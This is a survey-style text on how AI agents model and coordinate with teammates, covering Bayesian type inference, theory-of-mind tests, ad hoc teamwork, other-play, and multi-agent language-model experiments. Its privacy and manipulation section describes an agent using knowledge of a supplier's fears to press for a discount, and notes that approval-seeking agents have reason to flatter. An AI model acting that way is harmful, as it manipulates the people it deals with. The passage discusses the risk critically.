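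Suppose the buyer's agent considers two types for the contractor's checking agent. A thorough checker reads every invoice, apart from the occasional file it fails to open. A selective checker reads the flagged invoices and only a few of the others. The buyer's agent has no reason to favour either, so its prior (the probability before any evidence) is 0.5 for each. The log then shows that the checker skipped an unflagged invoice. The likelihood of this is 0.1 for a thorough checker and 0.8 for a selective one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

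P(selective | skipped) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

This result, the posterior, serves as the prior for the next observation.

The agent then chooses its best response, the action with the best expected result given these probabilities. Say that it costs the buyer's agent €5 to read an invoice itself, and that an invoice nobody reads costs the hospital €10 on average in undetected errors. Leaving the next unflagged invoice to the checker has an expected cost of €1 if the checker is thorough and €8 if it is selective. The agent weights these two figures by its current probabilities:

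| Latest observation | Probability that the checker is selective | Expected cost of leaving the next invoice to it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | €4.50 | Leave it |
| Skips an invoice | 0.89 | €7.22 | Read it |
| Reads one | 0.64 | €5.48 | Read it |
| Reads another | 0.28 | €2.98 | Leave it |

The full method also looks ahead and accounts for what the agent would learn from each action. The computation grows exponentially with the number of players and steps, so practical systems sample only some of the possible futures. Good average performance may be the wrong aim where errors are serious. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) first infer the teammates' types from past records, then accept only strategies that satisfy set safety limits with a chosen level of confidence. If no strategy qualifies, the method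 returns none.

The types can come from experts or from data. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes one project that took them from work that many students produced for an assignment.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy prove that if the true type is on the agent's list, has a prior probability above zero and never changes, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate. The agent may still not know which type it is dealing with. If the buyer's agent flags every invoice, thorough and selective checkers both read everything, so the agent can't tell them apart until it stops doing so.

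The method handles a teammate that changes type less well. Because it multiplies likelihoods, a single action that a type would never take reduces that type's probability to zero permanently. If the contractor switches its agent between two strict rules, both types end up at zero and the method can't predict anything. Adding the likelihoods instead avoids this, but it can mislead the agent about a teammate that never changes. For example, if a teammate always takes the same action and the other type on the list takes that action half the time, the probability of the true type settles at two thirds, however long the agent watches.

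### When the true type is missing

Now suppose the checker ignores flags and reads only invoices above €1,000. Of ten unflagged invoices, it reads the four above that amount and skips the other six. A selective checker is about 640 times as likely as a thorough one to produce this record, so the posterior probability of "selective" rises to 0.998. The buyer's agent then flags a suspicious €600 invoice, expecting the checker to read it. The checker skips it because it is below €1,000, so nobody reads it.

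An agent's posterior over another agent's possible types can't show that every type is wrong, because the probabilities always add up to one, however badly the types fit. It measures only how likely each type is relative to the others on the list, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy stress in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019). They propose a test that can reject a type without needing a better one. The agent uses the type to generate imaginary actions for the situations it has seen, scores the real and imaginary actions in several ways, and rejects the type if the real scores would be too unusual if the type were correct.

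Detecting the mistake depends heavily on the choice of scores. A selective checker would read at least four of ten unflagged invoices about 12% of the time, so the count alone gives little reason for suspicion. But four invoices picked at random would be the four most expensive only once in 210 times. A score that included price would therefore reveal the mistake, but someone would have to think of including it.

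An agent that has rejected every type it considered for its partner can fall back on a cautious plan, such as reading all the invoices itself. Some wrong types are harmless because they lead to the same action as the right one. Others can keep an agent from ever completing its task. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent has to choose the same side as a partner who alternates between left and right. The only type it considers predicts left when the partner will choose right, and right when the partner will choose left, so the agent picks the wrong side every time. Adding a type that learns from the partner's behaviour would eventually allow the agent to match its partner.

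### Learned and recursive models

A neural network can replace the fixed list of types. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on recordings of simple agents moving around small grid worlds. The network condensed each agent's past behaviour into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar agents. It then used the embedding to predict the agent's next moves. It also predicted that an agent would head for an object's old position if the object had moved while the agent couldn't see it.

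Embeddings can represent a teammate that falls between known types. But a person cannot tell from an embedding that, for example, a checker ignores small invoices, and predictions based on embeddings may fail for teammates unlike those in the training data. *ReCollab* (2025) instead keeps a readable list of types, and a language model assigns a teammate to one of them using a rubric that describes how each type behaves.

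Recursive models also represent what the teammate expects from others. The checker may skip unflagged invoices because it expects the buyer's agent to flag anything doubtful, while the buyer's agent flags nothing because it expects the checker to read everything. To notice the problem, the buyer's agent has to represent what the checker expects of it. This nesting could go on forever, and each level adds computation. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) limit the tests in *EnactToM* to three levels (one agent knows that another knows that a third knows something) because they consider deeper reasoning difficult even for people.

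### Shared plans and shared mental models

Teammates who agree on a plan need to guess less about each other. SharedPlans, a theory Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in the 1990s, sets out when a group has a joint plan rather than several individual ones. The members must agree on how to do the work, and each step needs someone who intends to do it and is able to. Members must also intend that the others succeed. Without that last condition, the contractor's agent could approve the customs papers, notice that the delivery address is wrong and do nothing. A plan may have gaps at the start, as long as the group has a way to fill them.

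Gal and Grosz describe a later extension for an agent that does not know which of several plans a person is following. They also report that the early work taught designers to build collaboration into an agent from the start because they can't add it later. In the hospital's channel, even a well-designed agent would have a shared plan only for installing the scanners, not for dividing the money.

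Psychologists use the term "shared mental models" for teammates' matching expectations about tasks, roles and procedures. These let a trauma team, for example, coordinate quickly with little discussion. Teammates don't all need the same knowledge if they know who knows what, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that groups often discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. They suggest that AI systems could help by keeping a shared record of evidence, assumptions and reasons for decisions, though designers would have to plan for this explicitly.

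### Written notes and rosters

Agents built on language models can keep their models of their teammates as ordinary text. The simplest form is a roster of who is in the channel, whom they work for, what they may decide and what they know about. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which a second agent keeps notes on the user for a coding agent to consult when an instruction is vague. The second agent stores the full record of past sessions, a summary of what the user wanted in each, and an overall profile of the user's preferences and working style.

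In a test on 500 programming problems with vague instructions and simulated users, the coding agent solved 59.7% with this help and 18.1% without it. The paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures, with a similar gap. Part of the gain may come from how the simulated users behaved. Some answered only one question at a time and could refuse to answer if asked too many, so an agent that knew their habits could get more information from them.

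Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, fully or with changes. The study had no comparison group, and a suggestion such as "keep your code edit minimal" would suit many programmers, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how well the system modeled each person.

People can read and correct written notes, but notes go out of date, and an agent may later treat an old guess as a fact. "Asked for a phone call on 3 May, while travelling" is a safer entry than "prefers phone calls". In a 2026 report, Mirsky and colleagues recommend letting a language model propose interpretations of what people do, while keeping the evidence, the uncertainty and the history in a structured record.

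### Tests of theory of mind during joint work

Many tests of theory of mind use questions about stories, such as where somebody will look for an object that someone else moved while they were out. In joint work, an agent has to notice without being asked that a colleague lacks a fact, and act on it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues call the ability to answer questions about such stories literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour accordingly functional theory of mind.

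Agents running on 2025 models often failed to coordinate with each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents different features to add to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both parts. One cause was that agents had wrong expectations about their partners. For example, agents overwrote each other's changes because they expected the two versions to merge cleanly.

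EnactToM, from May 2026, places agents in a simulated house where they know different things, can enter only certain rooms and can send few messages. It includes only tasks that agents had completed when they all had full information, to make sure that the difficulty lies in coordination. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models tested succeeded at any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their teammates knew. In one failure, the only agent that knew which table was the right one tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could.

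The score of zero on the hard tasks is weaker evidence about models in general than it seems. The program that created these tasks worked mostly from examples that earlier models had failed, and requiring a model to succeed in all three attempts is a strict standard. On the standard tasks, the gap between answering and acting reversed for some models. Gemini Pro completed 39% of these tasks and Gemini Flash 43%, but each answered only 28% of the questions correctly.

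*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports October tests of newer models. In its scheduling task, five people share their calendars, and later changes reach only some of them. The model must state what each person believes about all the calendars, and separately produce the best schedule given only what that person knows. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right but only 309 of the 455 schedules (68%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to perfect at both.

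Claude's errors seem to come more from weak scheduling than from a failure to use its understanding of people. In 96% of cases, the best schedule given all the facts was also the best given one person's limited knowledge, so the score mostly measured scheduling skill. Claude still got some schedules wrong when the researchers supplied the correct beliefs. Only 19 cases required the model to plan from a person's limited point of view. Gemini solved all 19, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 10 each.

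The same study included household tasks in which the model coordinated the work. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 37 or 38 of the 40 tasks. Claude did so even though, when a person had no way of knowing where an object was, it failed to recognise this more than half the time. An inaccurate picture of a teammate is often good enough because the task may not depend on the part that is wrong. The study ran each test only once, so small differences between the models may be chance.

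Sometimes an agent updates its picture of a teammate but keeps following a plan based on the old one. The buyer's agent might work out on Wednesday that the checker skips unflagged invoices, yet keep sending them unflagged because it set up the job that way on Monday. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) call this the belief-action gap in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. They measure it as the share of decisions in which an agent is right about what its partner is doing but acts inconsistently with that belief.

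Their own agent plays cooperative cooking games and uses Bayesian updating to track its partner's current task. Once its estimate of that task has been stable and confident, it drops its plan if the partner's actions become very unlikely given that estimate. This narrowed the gap. Simpler rules, such as making a new plan at regular intervals, could score about as well, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

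All these tests used simulated or AI teammates. They don't show how well an agent tracks what human colleagues know over weeks of work, when much of what they learn never appears in the channel. Agents also need to learn to work with new partners and to judge how reliable a source is, and each of these skills has its own research literature.

### What people believe about the agent

People need a model of the agent too, and they often get it wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a human colleague's role and reputation help others make sense of a mistake, but an AI system usually offers few such clues. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that good collaborators use an AI system's errors to infer what information it lacked, and update their model of it. For instance, if the contractor's agent approves an expired certificate, the buyer could check whether the agent had access to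 the current date before deciding that it can't read certificates.

Even an accurate understanding of a teammate can suddenly become wrong. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the team perform worse. People learn where a system tends to fail and check its work there, but an update can move the errors elsewhere.

Suppose the contractor's agent gets 90 of 100 certificates right and fails on all ten handwritten ones. The buyer knows this and checks those ten, so the pair gets everything right. After an update, the agent gets 95 right, including all the handwritten ones, but it now misreads five printed certificates. The buyer still checks only the handwritten ones, so the five new errors get through and the pair's score drops from 100 to 95 even though the agent has improved.

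Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that is 85 out of 90, or 94%. Developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this may reduce overall accuracy somewhat. Gal and Grosz describe work by Jonathan Martinez and colleagues that instead adapts updates to each user, which improved both accuracy and the fit with users' expectations.

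Teams that use a language model from an outside company usually can't retrain it. When they retest it after an update, they need a list of the cases it used to get right and now gets wrong, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Privacy and manipulation

A detailed model of a teammate is also a record of personal information. The session summaries in ToM-SWE, for example, include the user's emotional state. In a shared channel, an agent could build such a record on people who never chose to use the agent, such as the supplier's manager.

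Knowing what people want and fear also makes it easier to manipulate them. If the buyer's agent infers that the supplier is worried about late payment, it can offer prompt payment in return for a firm delivery date. It can also hold back the deposit until the supplier agrees to a discount. It doesn't need to lie, because a careful choice of true facts can change somebody's decision, as Mirsky and colleagues note in their 2026 report.

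One reply is that agents need far less information than they could collect. Gal and Grosz describe settings in which an agent has to reason only about the person's actions that interact with its own. The buyer's agent has to know that the electrician leaves at three, but not that they are collecting a child from school. This answers much of the privacy objection but does less to prevent manipulation, because goals and habits are among the most useful things in a teammate model and also the easiest to exploit.

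Another reply is that people can at least inspect written models. Banning them wouldn't stop agents from profiling people, since a language model with access to the channel's history can draw the same conclusions whenever it needs them. If the conclusions are in a file, people can correct or delete them. But in a team that spans several organisations, the supplier's manager can't normally open the notes that the hospital's agent keeps. European data protection law lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them, but they first have to suspect that it exists.

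Designers can also change what they reward. The 2026 report by Mirsky and colleagues recommends judging an agent by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately, rather than by whether they approve of it. An agent that aims for approval has a reason to flatter its users. Judging agents this way helps when the agent's owner wants people to decide well, but not when the hospital wants its agent to press the supplier for a discount, because the agent would then be doing what the hospital asked. The supplier's protection has to come from outside the agent, such as from a contract that fixes the date of the deposit.

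## Learning to work with unfamiliar partners

An agent that has watched a colleague for weeks can build a fair model of them, but it has almost no information about one it has just met. Suppose the contractor's agent breaks down three days before the installation and another firm's agent takes over its checks. The buyer's agent has never dealt with the replacement, and the two have to divide up the invoices correctly on the first morning. Until recently, researchers studied this problem mostly with small agents that play games, but they now also use agents that run on language models.

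### Private conventions

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. In self-play, the agent practises with a copy of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to explain why an agent trained this way can fail with other partners.

Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same one, the team scores that lever's value, and otherwise it scores nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent soon settles on the same 1-point lever as its copy, say the fourth, and gets a perfect score. An agent that somebody else trains in the same way may settle on the seventh and score just as well, but the two score nothing when paired with each other. Because the nine levers are interchangeable,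 two such agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

Both players would do better choosing the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out and a stranger can pick it by the same reasoning. Self-play never teaches this choice, because two copies that already agree on a 1-point lever would lose a tenth of a point by switching.

Self-play nevertheless produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why cooperation is different. In a game with a winner and a loser, an opponent who plays less than perfectly only helps the agent. In a shared task, the agent's plan depends on its partner doing their part, so an unexpected move hurts them both.

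### The ad hoc teamwork problem

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) named the general problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They describe a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park, where a few strangers rush to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the victim's breathing, but the strangers don't know who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they don't all speak the same language. The challenge is to build an agent that could do its share in such a group.

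They also propose a test for comparing two candidate agents. An evaluator takes a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with one candidate, and records the team's score. The evaluator then does the same with the other candidate in the same place, and repeats the comparison over many teams and tasks. The better ad hoc teammate is the one whose teams score more in total. The test measures a single agent because the rest of each team is the same for both candidates.

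In their 2022 survey, Mirsky and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this research. First, the agent has had no chance to agree on roles or signals with its teammates beforehand. Second, it can't change how they work, although its actions may influence what they do. Third, everyone shares a common goal, though they may also have private goals that don't conflict with it. The hospital's channel meets the third assumption when the parties are working to install the scanners, but not when they discuss who pays for a delay. Zero-shot coordination is a special case in which all the players receive the same reward. In the version Hu and colleagues study, the players also have no time to learn about each other during the game, and each can assume that the other has prepared to meet strangers.

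Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus showed in a mathematical model that an agent can teach teammates it can't reprogram. Suppose the hospital buyer's agent can use any of three couriers, which are on average zero, two and five hours late. The supplier's agent can use only the second and third. It doesn't know the averages, so it picks the one with the better record so far, which is the third because the second has had one bad day. If the buyer's agent sends its own next parcel with the second courier instead of the first, it loses about two hours. But if that parcel arrives promptly enough to make the second courier's record better than the third's, the supplier's agent will switch and save about three hours on each later parcel. Teaching is therefore worth more when many parcels remain.

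One approach to ad hoc teamwork, described in the previous section, is to work out a teammate's type from its behaviour. The methods below instead try to train an agent in advance to cope with any teammate it meets.

### Practising with an imitation of people

The first three methods date from 2019 to 2021 and are no longer current, but later work still builds on them and uses the same games.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then serve it in a dish, and each delivery earns both players the same reward. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network on half of the recordings to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then used reinforcement learning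 to train an agent with this network as its partner. They trained a second network the same way on the other half of the recordings and kept it for testing.

Agents that had learned by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitation person used for testing. The agent that had practised with an imitation person did much better in that test. In a study with 60 real people, it beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

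The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. A team can therefore get a decent score even when the human does all the adjusting.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues wanted agents that could work with strangers without any recordings of people. Their method, other-play, still trains an agent with a copy of itself but stops the pair from relying on arbitrary labels. If J is the expected score, π¹ the first player's strategy and π² the second's, self-play looks for the strategies that maximise

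J(π¹, π²).

Other-play maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a relabelling of the game, drawn at random, that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers, so one player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. A convention like "always pull the fourth" now fails in eight games out of nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, and the agent learns to pull it.

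The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of five colours in the right order, and a perfect score is 25. A player can use a hint to point out, for example, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Agents may learn to give these hints hidden meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. Other-play prevents such codes by shuffling the colours differently for each player.

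Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and then paired them up:

| Training method | Average score with own copy | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable, fit to discard or unknown. On its own, this task helped somewhat more than other-play, presumably because it ties an agent's moves to facts about the cards that any partner could share.

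Twenty members of a board game club played one game each with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used to start training, so even a high score with similarly trained agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

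One of other-play's main weaknesses is that the designer has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. These are easy to identify for the colours in Hanabi, but nobody could list them for a hospital's purchasing channel. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead has agents learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

Other-play also can't choose between conventions that don't depend on labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which players lose a point if they choose different levers. Players who happen to match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. The two rules score equally well and neither depends on a particular lever, so other-play can produce either one. An agent that repeats will then fail to coordinate with one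 that switches, even though both designers used the same method. Most people would presumably repeat, but nothing in the mathematics favours doing so.

### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, also used Overcooked, but with a simpler method they call fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each developed its own habits. They saved three versions of each: an untrained beginner, one that had reached half its final score, and the fully trained expert. They then trained a new agent with this whole pool of partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adjust to them.

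The beginners and half-trained versions were essential. The new agent and an imitation of a human player made 10.6 deliveries per game when the agent had trained with the full pool, but only 4.7 when it had trained with experts alone. With an untrained partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding agents with different network designs to the full pool didn't help further.

The new agent also did better with models that imitated human players than an agent that had trained with such a model. Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged that their own agent might have improved because its training partner behaved erratically, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but the later result suggests that training with varied partners can produce much of the improvement. The result isn't conclusive, because Strouse and colleagues based their imitations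 on only five recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than the alternatives, and people clearly preferred it as a partner.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried another way of producing variety in Hanabi. In its Any-Play method, a training partner receives a hidden number that determines its style of play, and the agent earns extra reward for guessing the number from the partner's moves. The partner therefore has to develop distinct styles, and the agent has to recognize them and adapt. The researchers paired the trained agent with more than 100 Hanabi agents from other algorithms, and it outscored the other agents in such mixed pairings. They consider this a better test than pairing agents from the same algorithm, which can make a method look more cooperative than it is. In August, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examined the related question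 of how well such methods withstand changes in implementation details.

The most recent methods generate training partners as needed. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on how simulated partners play, and the model can then produce new partners. A small amount of human data steers it towards partners that play like people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds adversarial training to search for partners the agent currently handles badly. Its test with 40 people used two of the hardest kitchens, including one where the cooks can make two different dishes and must agree on which to make.

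*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also varies the kitchens, and concentrates training on the pairings of kitchen and partner that produce low scores. Its agent beat the alternatives in all five test kitchens, though the partners in that comparison were AI agents rather than people. Two established methods for choosing what to practise, both based on regret (roughly, how far a result falls short of the best possible one), did worse than choosing at random.

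### Good scores from unwelcome partners

People may not want to play with an agent again even when it scores well. In 2021, Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi with one of the strongest learned agents and with one that followed hand-written rules. The learned agent scored no worse, but people strongly disliked it. The laboratory later reported that players called it confusing and unpredictable.

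*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a similar pattern across the field at the time. Learned agents had slightly overtaken rule-based agents in performance, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. The best rule-based agent averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

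The results from the two games may differ because a partner's intentions are easier to see in Overcooked, where people liked the higher-scoring agent. Anyone can see that a partner is carrying a plate to the pot. In Hanabi, a player has to work out why the partner gave a certain hint. A team can still score well after several baffling hints, but the human player has spent the game guessing. Office work is closer to Hanabi, because much of it consists of messages whose purpose the reader has to infer.

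Researchers have since tried to find out what makes a partner acceptable. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) examines which measurements from AI-only games predict people's preferences. The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play together, and selected some for games with people. A good predictor would be valuable because reinforcement learning needs far more games than people could play. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned one. Until measurements from AI-only games can reliably predict people's preferences, developers have to test the score and the human partner's experience separately.

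### Language models that do worse in pairs

Agents built on language models seem to avoid the lever problem. They have learned human conventions from text, and they can tell a stranger what they intend or ask a question. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these abilities to let a robot join an unfamiliar team of robots tidying a house. The newcomer and its teammates tell each other their abilities, such as how much they can lift. A language model then proposes several tasks for the newcomer, ranks them and checks the best one against what the others say they are doing. The method needs no training, but it does require a small amount of prior coordination, because teammates must answer in the expected way.

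Talking doesn't guarantee understanding, however. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate in any way they liked. Their score was the share of the shortest route they covered. If the exit was eight steps away and they ended two steps from it, they scored 0.75.

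For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About a third of the models did worse with two half-maps than with one full map. Nearly all of them did worse again, some drastically, when they worked with an independent copy of themselves. Small models made from larger ones by distillation tended to lose the most. Since the solo version with two half-maps contained the same information, the further loss came from having to work with a partner.

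Many failures began with a misunderstanding about how to describe the maze. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row. Neither noticed, because the start and exit lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same answer. The stronger model o3 usually avoided this by proposing a coordinate system in its first message, stating the start position and asking for the missing cells. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini tended to explain its symbols and leave the rest unspecified.

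The results therefore depended on who spoke first. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation, compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini opened. o3, the stronger model, partly adopted its partner's vague style and stopped trying to build a complete shared map. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, even if o3 then left. o3 helped less the longer the weak models had talked before it joined.

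All these models are now out of date, and a maze on a grid is very different from a purchasing channel. But the remedy takes little effort. When the replacement agent arrives at the hospital, the buyer's agent could start by stating which invoices are still unchecked, what "checked" means and who will read which ones.

Language models also create a coordination problem that self-play agents don't have. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started a software project at the same time, and 18 of them created a separate line of work (a "branch") with the same name. Choosing alike would have earned full points in the lever game, but it causes collisions in a shared project, where each agent needs its own name and task.

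### Swarms that build a game

In a larger test of coordination from the same report, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the common version once somebody merges it.

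Anthropic measured what share of these proposals the group merged. It also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents. The five models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Proposed changes merged | How the agents worked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in larger groups | In the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned them |
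| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Largely alone, with each agent keeping to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | In shared files to a greater extent than the others |

With 80 agents, the Opus 4.6 group opened 980 proposals and closed only a few. Agents in the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups solved this problem by avoiding each other. That is a sensible way to divide work, but it fails wherever one part has to fit another. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work. Merge rate alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of teamwork.

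The games were all bad. They didn't run at a speed that suited people, and players could hardly understand the controls. Anthropic had also tried giving the agents set roles and, in another version, making one of them a chief executive who assigned the work, but neither made much difference.

Agents did better when they didn't depend on each other. In another experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. If one agent missed a flaw, the others' work didn't suffer. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, whereas agents working separately in assigned places found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the assigned places. Inside them, the two methods were about equally efficient, so a large part of the group's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look.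 The agents in the group also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

In two projects on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents depended heavily on each other's work and succeeded. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof, written in the programming language Lean. Dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, with one researcher occasionally telling them what to prioritise.

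Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements still to be proved and shows what each one depends on. Agents could look up which statements were ready to work on and search for results to reuse. This is better evidence for the value of a shared record than the game experiment, because the goal stayed the same while the way of tracking the work changed.

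In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's guidance. They generated about a third as much text, and the new proof was a seventh as long as the old one. The comparison somewhat favors the larger team, which ran on a newer model and started with 47 results already proved in the September project, along with a list of 60 statements to prove and a one-sentence outline of the approach.

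The harness, meaning the software around the model, consisted mostly of ordinary tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine because a single shared one had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, so that two of them wouldn't unknowingly prove the same thing. Each also had its own branch of the code and could propose changes to the main version, where a grader checked the proofs. One agent, the lead, divided the problem into parts. The other 999 were helpers, instructed to expect work from the lead and to ask it when a task was unclear.

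According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, and stumble when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals and no fixed rank. But one version of the game-building swarms had a chief executive and got little from it. The task seems to matter at least as much as having a leader. A helper asked to prove a statement can tell exactly when it is done, but if a chief executive asks it to "make the combat fun", nobody can tell from the code whether it has succeeded.

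A checkable result also reduces the need for trust. Once Lean has accepted a proof, any agent can build on it without knowing who wrote it or how good that agent usually is. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes another case. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, and it passed an obvious test by building the Linux operating system's kernel. Some of the hospital's work can also be checked, such as adding up an invoice. But the agents can learn only from the ward, the electrician and the crew whether a Thursday delivery suits them.

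### The missing people

None of these experiments with language models included a person as a working member of the team. The researcher in the September project came closest, but acted as a manager who occasionally changed the priorities. The experiments that did include people used agents trained for a single game, and most lasted only a few rounds.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that their finding about first messages matters for people too, because in most work with AI a person speaks first. A vague request from a busy buyer might make a capable agent equally vague, as GPT-4.1 mini did with o3. Nobody tested this in the mazes. Agents may handle a vague person better than a vague agent, since developers have trained them mainly to help people.

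The substitution test that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 would suit mixed teams well. One could take a purchasing team that already works, replace one of its agents with each candidate in turn, and compare the results and how much the people had to adjust. But people, unlike the saved players in a training pool, remember the previous candidate, so each comparison would need new teams, or at least a different order of candidates in each team. It would also take weeks of people's working time, compared with minutes for a game.

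## How an AI system decides which teammate to believe

Partners who coordinate smoothly can still give each other wrong information. Suppose the supplier's agent and the warehouse's agent both tell the hospital's agent that the scanners will arrive on Thursday, while the courier's agent says Tuesday. The hospital's agent can't check where the lorry is, so it has to decide which of them to believe before it books the installation crew.

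### Ability and willingness

Artificial trust, an agent's own estimate of how far it can depend on somebody, always concerns a particular task. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a dissertation from Delft, formalises it roughly as

T(x, y, τ, ε) = Bₓ(W(y, x, τ, ε)).

Here x is the agent that trusts, y the teammate, τ the task and ε the circumstances. W is the teammate's actual trustworthiness, and Bₓ is the agent's belief about it. The agent can't observe W, so it has to infer it from cues in the teammate's behaviour. Which cues matter depends on the task. If success only requires being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only relevant trait.

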